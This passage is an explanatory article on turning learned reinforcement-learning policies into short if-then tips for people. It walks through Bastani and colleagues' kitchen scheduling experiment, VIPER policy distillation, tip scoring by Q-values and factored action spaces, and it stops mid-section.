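# Turning a learned policy into if-then advice that people can follow

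## Learned policies, if-then rules and the kitchen scheduling game

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is made. The program learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible situation. Learned policies now perform as well as people or better on many such tasks, but most are neural networks, which nobody can read as a set of instructions. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to extract from a good policy something a person could follow, usually a few short rules of the form "if this holds, do that".

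Turning a learned policy into if-then advice makes sense only if good strategies can be short, and some are. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) gives the example of physicians who have learned from experience to order laboratory tests as early as possible in a patient's visit. This advice fits in one line, but physicians are slow to discover it on the job because the course of a visit also depends on their many other decisions and on how congested the hospital is that day. The researchers also tested machine-extracted advice on more than 2,000 people, each of whom managed a small simulated kitchen.

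### States, actions, rewards and returns

A toy problem from Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* introduces the vocabulary. A mobile robot collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. The *state* is whatever about the present situation matters for what happens next, which for this robot is just whether the battery is high or low. The *actions* are the choices open in a state. On a high battery, the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. On a low battery, it can also return to its base and recharge. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, which is always a single number. It gets one point for each can and minus three if the battery dies during a search and somebody has to rescue it.

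A *policy* gives an action for every state or, in the more general version, a probability for each action. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a complete policy for the robot. The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects over a whole task, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that makes the expected total as large as possible. (For tasks that never end, textbooks usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor so that the sum stays finite. The kitchen game does end, and Bastani and colleagues use no discounting.)

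That leaves the *Q-value*, which is the return to expect from taking a given action now and following a stated policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{total reward from now on}\;\middle|\;\text{state } s,\ \text{action } a \text{ now},\ \text{policy } \pi \text{ afterwards}\right]$$

An example with invented numbers shows why it is needed. Suppose a period of searching brings in three cans on average and a period of waiting brings in one. A search on a low battery fails half the time. The robot then loses three points and collects no cans, but it comes back from its rescue fully charged. The battery is now low and two periods remain. In the last one, the robot will search if its battery is high and recharge if it is low.

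| Action on the low battery | Expected reward this period | Expected reward next period | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Search | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Recharge | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Anyone who looked only at the current period would wait. Recharging earns nothing now but has the highest Q-value because it leaves a full battery for the last period. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the kitchen study, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) say such tasks are hard for people because they involve this kind of trade-off between short-term and long-term reward.

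A reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy by acting, at first more or less at random, recording the rewards, and adjusting the policy so that actions with higher returns become more frequent. When the policy is a neural network, the algorithm adjusts a long list of numerical weights. Each decision is calculated from all the weights together, so a person cannot read the list as a rule.

### What a readable policy looks like

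The robot's two-state policy is too small to show how readable forms differ, so in this version the robot also senses whether the office is crowded, which gives four states. In a crowded office, people will bring cans to the robot, and waiting saves battery. A sensible policy is to recharge whenever the battery is low, and otherwise to wait if the office is crowded and search if it is empty.

The shortest readable form is a single if-then rule:

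> If the battery is low, recharge.

This rule specifies an action in only two of the four states. Bastani and colleagues write such a rule as a pair (ψ, a), where ψ is a condition that is true or false in each state and a is the action to take when it is true. A rule given to a person as advice is a *tip*. It replaces the person's own choice where the condition holds and doesn't change what they do in other states.

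A rule list covers everything, because its last line catches whatever the earlier lines missed:

> 1. If the battery is low, recharge.
> 2. Otherwise, if the office is crowded, wait.
> 3. Otherwise, search.

The order of the lines matters. If the line about the crowd comes first, a robot with a low battery will stay among the office workers, collecting cans, until the crowd goes home.

A decision tree arranges the same tests as branches:

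```
Is the battery low?
|-- yes: recharge
|-- no:  Is the office crowded?
         |-- yes: wait
         |-- no:  search
```

Every decision starts at the top and follows one path down to an action. A tree with two questions is as easy to read as the list. But each extra level can double the number of endpoints, so a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 of them. Ringer and Tokic (2026) observe in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that the rules produced by converting a trained policy into a tree often remain too complex to understand.

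In a flowchart, paths can also rejoin and loop back:

```
(A) Is the battery low?
      yes -> recharge, then go to (B)
      no  -> go to (B)
(B) Is the office crowded?
      yes -> wait, then go to (A)
      no  -> search, then go to (A)
```

The flowchart gives the same action as the list and the tree in all four states, but unlike them, it describes a procedure that unfolds over time. After recharging, the robot goes straight to the question about the crowd because it doesn't need to check a battery it has just filled. Someone following a flowchart has to remember where they are in it, but they can skip questions whose answers they already know.

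*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, in which the forms used for readable policies include rules, decision trees, graphs, equations and programs. When researchers trained a readable stand-in for an opaque policy, they most often used a decision tree (17 papers).

### The kitchen game

Bastani and colleagues put the player in charge of a burger kitchen with four orders to fill and three virtual workers (a chef, a sous-chef and a server). Each burger needs three subtasks (chopping the meat, cooking the burger and plating it), and each subtask becomes available only when the one before it is complete. Time moves in steps called ticks. At each tick, the player drags available subtasks onto idle workers, or leaves a worker idle, and then presses a button to move on. Assignments are final, and each keeps the worker busy for a fixed number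 of ticks. The goal is to finish all four burgers in as few ticks as possible, with a limit of 50.

The kitchen game, styled after the video game *Overcooked*, is a version of the job shop scheduling problem from operations research. In that problem, jobs consist of steps in a fixed order, and somebody has to decide which machine does which step and when. The game is harder than the basic problem because its "machines" differ in speed, each in its own way. It involves no chance. Bastani and colleagues wanted a game whose best strategy players would not see immediately but could work out from only a few rounds with enough thought.

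They publish the number of ticks that each worker needs for each subtask:

| | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The table is a good guide to who is fast at what, but it is unreliable for working out schedules. The full team could finish in 14 ticks based on these times alone, but Bastani and colleagues give the optimum as 20, so the game must add time that the table omits.

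Players never see this table. The screen shows a median time for each subtask, and players learn how long a particular worker takes only by assigning that worker the subtask. The instructions also include a target. Bastani and colleagues told players of the full kitchen that most people finish in 26 ticks and the best in 20, as their screenshots show.

The terms used for the robot also apply to the game. A state records which subtasks are complete, what each worker is doing and how many ticks of that job are left. An action is a set of assignments of available subtasks to free workers, so one action can include several decisions. The reward is −1 for every tick until the last burger is ready. A round of 26 ticks therefore has a return of −26, and the policy with the highest return is the one that finishes fastest. Sutton and Barto describe the same reward for a robot escaping from a maze.

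The game is difficult because the player must decide when to leave a worker idle. Suppose the server becomes free while the only available subtasks are burgers waiting to be cooked. The server is by far the slowest cook in the kitchen but the fastest plater. If the player assigns the server to cook, a burger starts cooking at once, but it takes three times as long as it would with the chef, and the server can't plate other burgers when they come off the grill. If the player lets the server wait, the server will be free for plating, but a third of the staff does nothing for some ticks. The better choice depends on who else is about to become free, how soon a burger will need plating and how much cooking is left. The player loses one point for the tick either way, so the two choices differ only in their Q-values, not in their immediate reward.

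Bastani and colleagues use two versions of the game. In the fully staffed version the player has all three workers, and the shortest possible finish is 20 ticks. In the understaffed version the chef is away, and the shortest possible finish is 34. Their account of the best play in each comes to this:

| | Fully staffed, 20 ticks | Without the chef, 34 ticks |
|---|---|---|
| First tick | All three workers chop | Both workers chop |
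| Chopping | No fixed shares beyond the opening | Sous-chef three burgers, server one |
| Cooking | Chef three burgers, sous-chef one (the second), server none | Two burgers each |
| Plating | Server three burgers, sous-chef one, chef none | Two burgers each |
| Idle time | Server waits when the third burger is ready to cook, then plates the first cooked one | None |

With a full team, the player should let the server wait. The chef grills so quickly that giving a burger to the server would only slow the team down. The player should also keep the chef away from plating, because it would keep the best cook from cooking for a long time.

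Without the chef, cooking becomes the bottleneck, and the server has to do half of it despite being slow at it. The order of jobs also matters. The server's first three jobs must be chopping, cooking and cooking again, while the sous-chef must chop two burgers before starting to cook. Later, the player must leave the second cooked burger unplated until the third and fourth are cooked, even though it is ready to go out. Each of these moves looks like a mistake when the player makes it. Experience with the full kitchen adds to the difficulty, because it teaches players that the server should never cook. When the researchers asked people who had played only the full kitchen to imagine the chef gone, that was the advice they gave most often.

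A list of the key moves describes one flawless round, so it no longer applies once a player makes, say, a poor assignment at the second tick. A policy specifies what to do in every position a player could reach, including those that follow mistakes. Each burger can have none, one, two or all three of its subtasks complete, so four burgers give 4⁴ = 256 combinations, before counting who is busy with what and for how much longer. Bastani and colleagues judged the number of states too large for dynamic programming, which computes the value of every state exactly, so they trained a neural network instead. The network was small by current standards, with 50 units in its hidden layer, and was trained for 10,000 steps. A network like this, which performs the task well but doesn't explain its choices, is called an *expert policy*, and the advice has to be derived from it.

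The expert policy specifies an action for a vast number of states, but a person can use perhaps one sentence of it. In pilot studies, Bastani and colleagues gave players several tips in combination, and the players could not use them, even though such combinations might be part of an optimal strategy.

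## Copying a policy and correcting a person

A researcher can turn an expert policy into advice in two ways. The first is *distillation*, which trains a simple, readable policy to imitate the expert and gives people that copy to use in every state. The second is to look at what people already do and correct the actions that hurt their results most. Bastani and colleagues chose correction for the kitchen game, but they built their method from an earlier distillation method, and the two use most of the same mathematics.

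Copying a policy and correcting a person lead to different advice. A copy has to include everything the expert does, even the moves nobody gets wrong. A tree that copies the expert in the full kitchen needs a branch for the opening move, which sets all three workers chopping, but a tip about that move doesn't help a player who already makes it. The best tip therefore depends on who receives it, unlike the best copy.

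### How VIPER distils a policy

The obvious way to copy an expert is to record the action it takes in each state it visits, then fit a decision tree to the records. This works until the copy makes a mistake and reaches a state that the expert avoids. The records contain no example of what to do there, so more mistakes are likely. For example, a perfect player of the full kitchen never lets the server cook, so records of its play don't show what to do when the server is stuck at the grill for 12 ticks.

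An algorithm from 2011 called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") gets around this. The student performs the task, and the expert only supplies the right answers afterwards. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added information about how much a mistake costs in each state. They named the result VIPER. It repeats five steps:

1. Let the current tree perform the task several times. (On the first pass there is no tree yet, so the expert performs it.)
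2. For every state that came up, write down the action the expert would take there, whatever the tree did.
3. Add these examples to the ones from all earlier passes.
4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, choosing a state more often the more a mistake there can cost.
5. Fit a new decision tree to this training set.

After a fixed number of passes, VIPER returns the tree that did best in validation. The weight in step 4 is

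$$w(s)=V^*(s)-\min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

V\*(s) is the return that the expert collects from state s onward. The other term is the return if the worst action is taken in s and the expert then takes over. When the can-collecting robot had a low battery and two periods left, recharging had a Q-value of 3 and waiting had a Q-value of 1, so that state gets a weight of 2. A state where every action leads to the same return gets a weight of zero and never enters the training set. The software that fits the tree needs no changes, because the weights only affect which examples it receives.

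When the expert is a network that outputs a probability for each action but no Q-values, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama use the logarithm of the probability in place of the Q-value. An action that the expert almost never takes therefore gets a large penalty.

### High fidelity with a low return

*Fidelity* is how often the copy chooses the same action as the expert. It is easy to measure, and plain DAgger trains for it. But a harmless difference from the expert lowers fidelity as much as a disastrous one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama prove this with a small artificial task, which is easiest to picture as a row of rooms.

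With numbers filled in, the task looks like this. A walker starts in the middle room and has 99 rooms on either side. The 98th room on the left has a door to a prize of 300 points. The last room on the right holds a prize of 299.5. The expert walks left and takes the door, and if someone put it down in a room on the right, it would turn around and do the same. Two very simple copies compare as follows:

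| Copy | Rooms where it matches the expert | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 99 of 100 | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 100 | 299.5 |

The left-going copy goes past the only door that matters and ends up in an empty room. The right-going copy differs from the expert almost everywhere and loses half a point.

VIPER's weights would not help here. In this task, trying a door that doesn't exist ends the walk with nothing, so every room before the two ends has a ruinous action and they all get the same weight. What does separate the two copies is the cost of the action that a copy π really takes:

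$$\ell(s,\pi)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi(s))$$

For the left-going copy, this loss is 300 points at the door and zero everywhere else. For the right-going copy, it is zero until the last step, because the walker can still turn back, and half a point at the last step. VIPER's weight is an upper limit on this loss, and the program can calculate that limit without knowing what the next tree will do.

Most tasks are kinder to the weights than the row of rooms. In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move matters little while the ball is flying away and a great deal just before it arrives. The researchers compared VIPER with plain DAgger on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score:

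| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree trained for fidelity uses most of its branches to get unimportant moves right. Theory also supports weighting mistakes by how much reward they lose. If one mistake can forfeit all later reward, DAgger's guarantee allows a loss that grows with the square of the task's length. With this weighting, the loss grows only in proportion to the length, as long as the student is accurate in the critical states. The proof doesn't cover decision trees, though, so the evidence for VIPER itself comes from experiments like the one with Pong.

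### Growing a small tree directly

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama wanted trees that software could check, for instance to prove that a controller never loses a simplified version of Pong. Software can handle a large tree, but their tree for playing Pong perfectly contains 384 yes-or-no questions, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through VIPER's deep trees themselves. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

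A more basic weakness of copying is that if no tree of a readable size resembles the expert, the closest copy may perform badly, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) observes. In the row of rooms, which is an extreme case, a student that can learn only "always left" or "always right" imitates the expert best by choosing the policy that earns no reward.

The alternative is to learn a readable policy from the task itself, without an expert to imitate. Saulières counts 54 works that do this and 34 that fit a readable stand-in to an opaque policy. One of the 54 is *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019). Its algorithm starts with a tree that has no questions, so it treats every state alike. While the program learns by trial and error, it keeps provisional Q-values for questions it could add. A candidate question splits the states at one endpoint of the tree into two groups.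 The question's value is the improvement from choosing the best action for each group separately, multiplied by how often those states come up.

The program adds the best question only if its value exceeds a threshold. The threshold drops slightly each time no question qualifies and returns to its starting level after each addition. This rule is "conservative" because it requires a large gain soon after a change and accepts a smaller one only after a long wait, when the estimates are more reliable.

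Roth and colleagues tested Conservative Q-Improvement on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They compared it with an older method that adds a question whenever doing so would make the Q-values more accurate, even if the robot's actions would stay the same. Over ten trials, the older method's trees averaged 194 nodes and a reward of −75.7, while those from Conservative Q-Improvement averaged 20 nodes and −18.6. When the researchers tuned Conservative Q-Improvement for small trees, it always produced a tree with seven nodes, three of which were questions. In nine of those ten trials, the small tree earned almost as much reward as its larger trees had, and in the other, the method failed to learn the task.

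A person could use these trees, at least on a task this simple. (Roth and colleagues assume that smaller trees are easier to understand, but did not test this on people.) The disadvantage is that the tree has to learn the policy as well as explain it. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* notes that methods of this kind cannot use neural networks, which learn much better. VIPER, by contrast, can copy any network, however it was trained.

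### The tip as an override

Both VIPER and Conservative Q-Improvement produce a complete policy without considering how anybody plays now. A tip starts from the person. Write π_H for the person's own policy. Nobody can observe it directly, but logs of past play record which actions it led to. Bastani and colleagues define an operation, written ⊕, that combines this policy with a tip ρ = (ψ, a):

$$(\pi_H\oplus\rho)(s)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if }\psi(s)\text{ is true}\\ \pi_H(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

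Suppose an operator steers the can-collecting robot by hand and always sends it searching. Adding the tip "if the battery is low, recharge" produces a policy of recharging on a low battery and searching on a high one, which the operator already does.

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. The best tip ρ maximizes J(π_H ⊕ ρ). This definition assumes that the person follows the tip whenever it applies. Bastani and colleagues know that people often don't, but they found it hard to predict which tips people would adopt, so they looked for the tip that would help most if adopted.

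Nobody has data on J(π_H ⊕ ρ), because the logs come from people who played without the tip. Testing every candidate tip on a new group of players would provide this data but would be far too expensive, so Bastani and colleagues estimate a tip's effect from the existing logs.

### Pricing mistakes one at a time

Their estimate relies on a result that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama also used for VIPER, usually known as the performance-difference lemma. Let π\* be the optimal policy, and let V\* and Q\* be the returns to expect when π\* takes over. Then for any policy π,

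$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,\pi(s_t))\Big)\right]$$

The sum is over the states reached by following π, and each term is the ℓ from the row-of-rooms example. A policy's total shortfall is therefore the sum of the losses from its individual mistakes, with each loss calculated as if every later action were optimal.

In the kitchen, the ticks lost to each mistake add up to the player's total shortfall. In an invented round in the full kitchen, a perfect player finishes in 20 ticks. Another player has the chef plate a burger early on, which raises the best possible finish to 23 ticks, and later lets the server cook, which raises it to 25. The player makes no more mistakes and finishes in 25. Three of the five extra ticks come from the first mistake and two from the second, because every other move left the best possible finish unchanged. In a game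 with chance, the losses add up to the shortfall on average.

*Learning Best Practices*, an early version of the kitchen study by Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri from March 2021, stated the lemma without the V\* term, so it counted the same ticks repeatedly. In a perfect round, the Q-values are −20, −19 and so on up to −1, which add up to −210 rather than −20. The researchers later corrected the error. It did not affect which tip they chose, because the V\* term drops out when tips are compared.

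To find the benefit of a tip, they apply the lemma twice, once to the person without the tip and once to the person with it, and subtract. The benefit is

- the cost of the person's mistakes in the states they reach without the tip,
- minus the cost of their remaining mistakes in the states they reach with it.

The logs are enough to estimate the cost without the tip. The cost with the tip involves states that nobody has recorded. So Bastani and colleagues assume that the tip barely changes which states come up. Both sums then run over the same states, the V\* terms cancel, and what remains is

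$$J(\pi_H\oplus\rho)-J(\pi_H)\approx\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(Q^*\big(s_t,(\pi_H\oplus\rho)(s_t)\big)-Q^*\big(s_t,\pi_H(s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

What the person did without the tip is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on the ranking. The score of a tip is therefore a single sum over the logged moves:

$$\text{score}(\rho)=\sum_{(s,b)\,\in\,\text{logs}}Q^*\big(s,(b\oplus\rho)(s)\big)$$

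Here b is the action the player took in state s, and ⊕ replaces it with the tip's action if the condition holds. The program goes through the old rounds, changes each move the tip applies to, and adds up the Q-values. It does this for every candidate tip and keeps the one with the highest total.

A tip doesn't help in states where the players already did what it prescribes. It helps more in states where their usual move did more harm. This measure is finer than VIPER's weight because it uses the mistakes recorded in the players' logs, while VIPER's weight is based on the worst action a tree might choose.

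### Consequences against frequency

To see how the score works, suppose there are 100 logged states and two candidate rules, each prescribing the optimal action where the players did something else.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| States in which the rule applies | 40 | 10 |
| Ticks saved in each | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total ticks saved | 4 | 10 |
| Moves that now match the optimal policy | 40 | 10 |

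Rule B saves more ticks than rule A, although it applies a quarter as often. Someone who only wanted players to play like the optimal policy would choose rule A.

Bastani and colleagues included that alternative in their experiment as a baseline. It uses a count C\*(s, a) of how often the optimal policy reaches state s and takes action a. In the notation used above, the 2025 article gives the baseline's choice as the tip that maximises

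$$\sum_{(s,b)\,\in\,\text{logs}}C^*(s,b)$$

This cannot be right, because the tip appears nowhere in the expression and every tip would get the same total. The accompanying text describes the baseline as the same objective with Q\* replaced by C\*, so $C^*(s,b)$ should read $C^*\big(s,(b\oplus\rho)(s)\big)$. Bastani and colleagues print it that way in the March 2021 version, where they also use the logarithm of one plus the count so that very common moves don't dominate the total.

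With the formula corrected, both methods use the same logs and change the same moves. They differ only in that one values a move by its consequences, while the baseline values it by how common it is in optimal play. The baseline has the same weakness as a tree trained for fidelity. In the understaffed kitchen, it selected the tip "Sous-chef should plate twice", which is correct but concerns the end of the round. Players who received this tip did worse than players who received none.

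### Do tips leave the visited states unchanged?

The score rates each move as if perfect play followed. Real players will not play perfectly, but this is not a serious flaw on its own, because later mistakes are scored separately. In the round that ended after 25 ticks, the early mistake lost the player three ticks and the later one lost two, and the total was right even though the player was far from perfect.

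The score becomes inaccurate when a tip changes those later entries. Suppose a tip leads to an unfamiliar position from which a perfect player would finish four ticks sooner, but the actual player wastes six extra ticks there. The player finishes two ticks later than before, yet the score still records a gain of four. If a tip instead leads to positions that are easier to handle, the player makes fewer mistakes afterwards and the score is too low. The assumption of perfect play and the assumption about visited states therefore amount to one assumption, that the tip doesn't change the player's other mistakes.

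Bastani and colleagues reply that in practice they did not see the distribution of states shift substantially, but they give no measurement with this remark. It also seems at odds with their explanation, in the same article, that the baseline's tip did harm because people who apply a tip move into "new unseen portions of the state space" and have to learn to act well there.

The rules of the game also make it unlikely that the states stay much the same. If a player assigns the server to cook, the server is busy for the next 12 ticks, which changes every decision in that period. The better defence of the score is that it only has to rank the tips. It can misestimate the ticks saved and still put the best tip first, provided its errors are smaller than the gaps between candidates. Nobody has tested the ranking as a whole, since the experiment compared only the top choice with the baseline's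 tip, a tip that earlier players had voted for, and no tip.

For the understaffed kitchen, Bastani and colleagues expected the average player to save 1.8 ticks by following the chosen tip. In the averages reported in *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, players who saw the tip finished their last round about 0.7 ticks sooner than players who saw no tip. But the prediction assumes that everyone follows the tip, and many players who saw it did not, so we can't tell from the gap how much of the prediction's error comes from the change in states.

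### How the researchers estimated the score

Computing the exact Q\* was infeasible for a game of this size, so Bastani and colleagues used the Q-values of their expert policy, a small neural network, instead. They trained the network by policy gradient, a method that nudges its weights in directions that raise the return. Its input was a list of yes-or-no features covering which subtasks were available, what each worker was doing and how far the round had progressed. The lemma also holds for an imperfect expert, as long as V\* and Q\* describe that expert's returns. It then measures the distance to the expert rather than to the optimum.

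To get Q-values for this expert, they fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. According to the March 2021 version, they trained it to predict the reward still to come after each move, using rounds the expert had played.

This is a weak point, because scoring a tip means comparing the recommended move with the player's move, and players make mistakes that a good expert rarely or never makes. The forest was trained on few examples of those mistakes, so its estimates of how much they worsen the result are partly guesswork. The problem looks worse in light of a footnote in the same version, which states that the expert takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability. In a game without chance, an expert that always did so would play the same round every time. The training rounds must have had some other source of variety, but Bastani and colleagues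 do not describe it.

For the logs, they recruited people to play without tips. The usable data came from 183 people in the full kitchen and 172 who went on to the understaffed one. The researchers scored tips only on the worst-performing quarter, or about 45 people in each version, because those players had the most to gain. They expected the chosen tips to save this group 3.6 ticks in the full kitchen and 4.4 in the understaffed one, compared with 2.1 and 1.8 for players in general. The choice of group turned out not to affect the choice of tip. Using the worse half of the players, or all of them, gave the same two tips, "Chef should never plate" and "Server should cook twice". (The program scored narrower rules than these and merged them by adding their scores.)

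### The two filters

Before choosing a winner, Bastani and colleagues removed two kinds of candidate rules. One kind was any rule that applied in less than 10% of the states in the players' data. The estimate for such a rule rests on few examples, so it can be far too high by chance, and a method that picks the highest of many scores is especially likely to pick one of these overestimates. The filter can also remove useful rules. Rule B in the invented example applies in exactly 10 of 100 states and just passes. If it applied in nine, the filter would remove it, even though it would still save nine ticks and rule A saves only four.

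Bastani and colleagues also dropped any rule that disagreed with the expert more than half the time. Such a rule can still score highly because the score does not measure agreement with the expert. Suppose the expert's move is best, the rule's move is nearly as good, and the players' usual move is terrible. The rule then helps a great deal without ever matching the expert. The researchers excluded these rules because advice that is frequently incorrect could confuse people or make them distrust the tips.

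The published wording leaves some doubt about how disagreements were counted. It refers to more than 50% of all the state-action pairs in the players' data. By that count, a rule that applied in 40% of states could never fail, even if it was wrong every time. The March 2021 version counts only the states in which the rule applies, which is surely the intended meaning.

Both thresholds are judgement calls. The researchers report in the online appendix that replacing the 50% limit with 30% or 70% leads to the same tips, but the table that should show this lists "Leave some idle" and "Server cooks once" in every row. Earlier players chose these tips by vote, and the filter had no part in selecting them. "Server cooks once" even contradicts the algorithm's own tip for the understaffed kitchen. The table's caption also refers to the human tips, so the researchers seem to have pasted in the wrong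 results. The table for the different groups of players, in the same part of the appendix, does list the algorithm's tips and supports the claim made for it. The claim about the 50% limit may be true, but its table doesn't support it. The appendix's checks on how the tips were chosen don't vary the 10% limit.

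## Splitting a joint action into single assignments

In the kitchen game, a player may give work to the whole team before pressing the button to move on. A choice that fixes several decisions at once is a *joint action*, and each of its parts, such as "the server cooks burger 2", is a *single assignment*. Bastani and colleagues searched for advice about single assignments because rules about joint actions are of little use to people. But a single assignment can be good or bad depending on what the other workers do.

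### Why joint actions make unusable rules

If a rule for the opening of the full kitchen prescribed a joint action, it might look like this:

> If all three workers are free and no burger is chopped, the chef chops burger 1, the sous-chef chops burger 2 and the server chops burger 3.

The rule is correct, but because the burgers are identical, 23 other ways to set all three workers chopping are just as good. A program that treats the 24 versions as different actions has to learn the value of each one separately. It will also correct players who made an equally good move with different burgers.

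Such a rule rarely applies after the opening, because the three workers chop at different speeds and are seldom all free at once again. A joint action also doesn't show which of its parts matters. If the only mistake in a move is that the chef is plating, a rule that replaces the whole move needlessly reassigns the other two workers.

Then there is the number of joint actions. Bastani and colleagues say there can be as many as

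$$\frac{k!}{(k-m)!}$$

where k is the total number of subtasks and m is the number of workers. Four burgers with three subtasks each make 12 subtasks. The first worker can take any of the 12, the second any of the remaining 11 and the third any of the remaining 10, which gives 1,320 joint actions.

This figure includes moves that the game forbids, such as chopping and plating the same burger at once, and it leaves out moves in which somebody stays idle. At any one moment, each burger has at most one available subtask, so the player chooses from at most four. If all three workers are free, the options are:

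| Workers who receive a subtask | Joint actions |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Two | 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 |
| Three | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 |
| Total | 73 |

The number of different joint actions rises to 1,009 over a whole round, because each burger in a joint action can be waiting for any of its three subtasks.

Splitting reduces this to 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 single assignments, one for each combination of order, subtask and worker. At most 12 of them are possible at any moment.

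### Rules about one order, one subtask and one worker

For each single assignment, the program considers a rule of this form:

$$\text{if }(\text{order}=o\;\wedge\;\text{subtask}=s\;\wedge\;\text{worker}=w)\text{ then assign }(o,s)\text{ to }w$$

One of the 36 rules is "if the order is burger 1, the subtask is cooking and the worker is the chef, then assign the cooking of burger 1 to the chef". The conditions repeat the action because they describe the assignment that the player is considering, not the situation in the kitchen. The rule means "if you can have the chef cook burger 1, do it". It doesn't depend on how much cooking is left or who is about to become free, although the expert policy uses both.

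Even these rules were too complicated for players, so Bastani and colleagues also removed the order. They suggest that the original if-then rules could still suit tasks where people have more time for each decision.

Splitting also complicates the scoring. The program scores a tip by replacing a player's logged move with the tip's action, but a tip about one assignment replaces only part of the move. Suppose the player had the sous-chef cook burger 1 and the chef chop burger 4. A rule that gives the cooking of burger 1 to the chef leaves the sous-chef with nothing to do and burger 4 unchopped. Calculating a Q-value requires specifying what the sous-chef does instead, and Bastani and colleagues do not explain in the 2025 article how they determined this.

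### When splitting loses nothing

The rest of the move would not matter if every assignment had a value of its own. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, study this possibility for medical treatment, where one decision can combine several drugs. They write a joint action as a list of D components, **a** = (a₁, …, a_D), and assume that its Q-value is a sum:

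$$Q^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a})=\sum_{d=1}^{D}q_d(s,a_d)$$

Each term can depend on the whole state but on only one component of the action. If this holds in the kitchen, moving the chef from chopping to cooking changes the total by the same amount whatever the server is doing. A player can then find the best joint action by making the best choice for each worker separately.

Tang and colleagues prove that the sum is exact if the task is really several independent tasks running side by side. For each component d, there must be some summary z_d of the state that contains all that matters for that component. Three conditions must then hold:

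- **Transitions:** each summary changes independently of the others, so the probability of the next summaries is the product of the terms $p_d(z'_d\mid z_d,a_d)$.
- **Rewards:** the reward is a sum, $r(s,\mathbf{a})=\sum_d r_d(z_d,a_d)$.
- **Policy:** the policy chooses each component separately, so $\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid s)=\prod_d \pi_d(a_d\mid z_d)$.

Two robots that collect cans in different buildings meet all three conditions if each has its own battery and acts on its own battery level. They break the first condition if they share a charger. They break the second if they earn a bonus only when both bring back a can, and the third if one goes searching only when the other has a full battery.

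The proof works backwards from the end of the task. With one step left, the Q-value is the reward, which is a sum by assumption. If the Q-value is a sum with some number of steps left, it is also a sum with one more step left, because the components change independently and the policy treats them separately. The proof holds as long as the summaries exist, even if nobody knows what they are.

If each worker is treated as a component, the kitchen violates all three conditions. The workers take subtasks from the same four burgers, the round ends only when the last burger is ready, and the expert policy bases each assignment on the whole team. Splitting may still work, because none of the conditions is necessary. Tang and colleagues construct a small task that violates all three and still has Q-values that are exact sums. They also derive a necessary condition, but checking it requires the exact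 transition probabilities and rewards.

Even when the sum is only approximate, it greatly reduces the number of values that a program has to learn. If |S| is the number of states and |A_d| the number of choices for component d, the count falls from

$$|S|\prod_{d=1}^{D}|A_d|\qquad\text{to}\qquad|S|\left(\sum_{d=1}^{D}|A_d|-D+1\right)$$

With five dose levels for each of two treatments, a program needs nine values per state instead of 25. In the kitchen, the 73 joint actions at one moment would need 13 values, one for leaving everyone idle and one for each of the 12 possible assignments. A program with few examples can therefore estimate each value from more data.

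### Two drugs that are safe only apart

To measure how much harm an inexact sum does, Tang and colleagues use a bandit, a task with a single decision and no later consequences. The decision has two components with two options each. The options are directions of movement, but each component could equally be a drug that a doctor gives or withholds. Giving neither drug is worth 0, drug A alone 1, drug B alone α, and both together 1 + α + β. β is the *interaction*, the part of the combined effect that the separate effects don't account for.

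A sum has no place for β. If all four combinations count equally, the closest sum (by least squares) spreads the interaction over all of them:

| Treatment | True value | Value in the closest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −β/4 |
| Drug A | 1 | 1 + β/4 |
| Drug B | α | α + β/4 |
| Both | 1 + α + β | 1 + α + 3β/4 |

Every value is wrong unless β is zero, but the best treatment often stays the same. Suppose the two drugs are equally good, so α = 1. If β = 1, the drugs reinforce each other, and giving both correctly has the highest sum. Tang and colleagues find that the treatment with the highest sum is the best one whenever β is at least −1, which includes mildly harmful interactions.

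Below that, the sum goes wrong in two ways:

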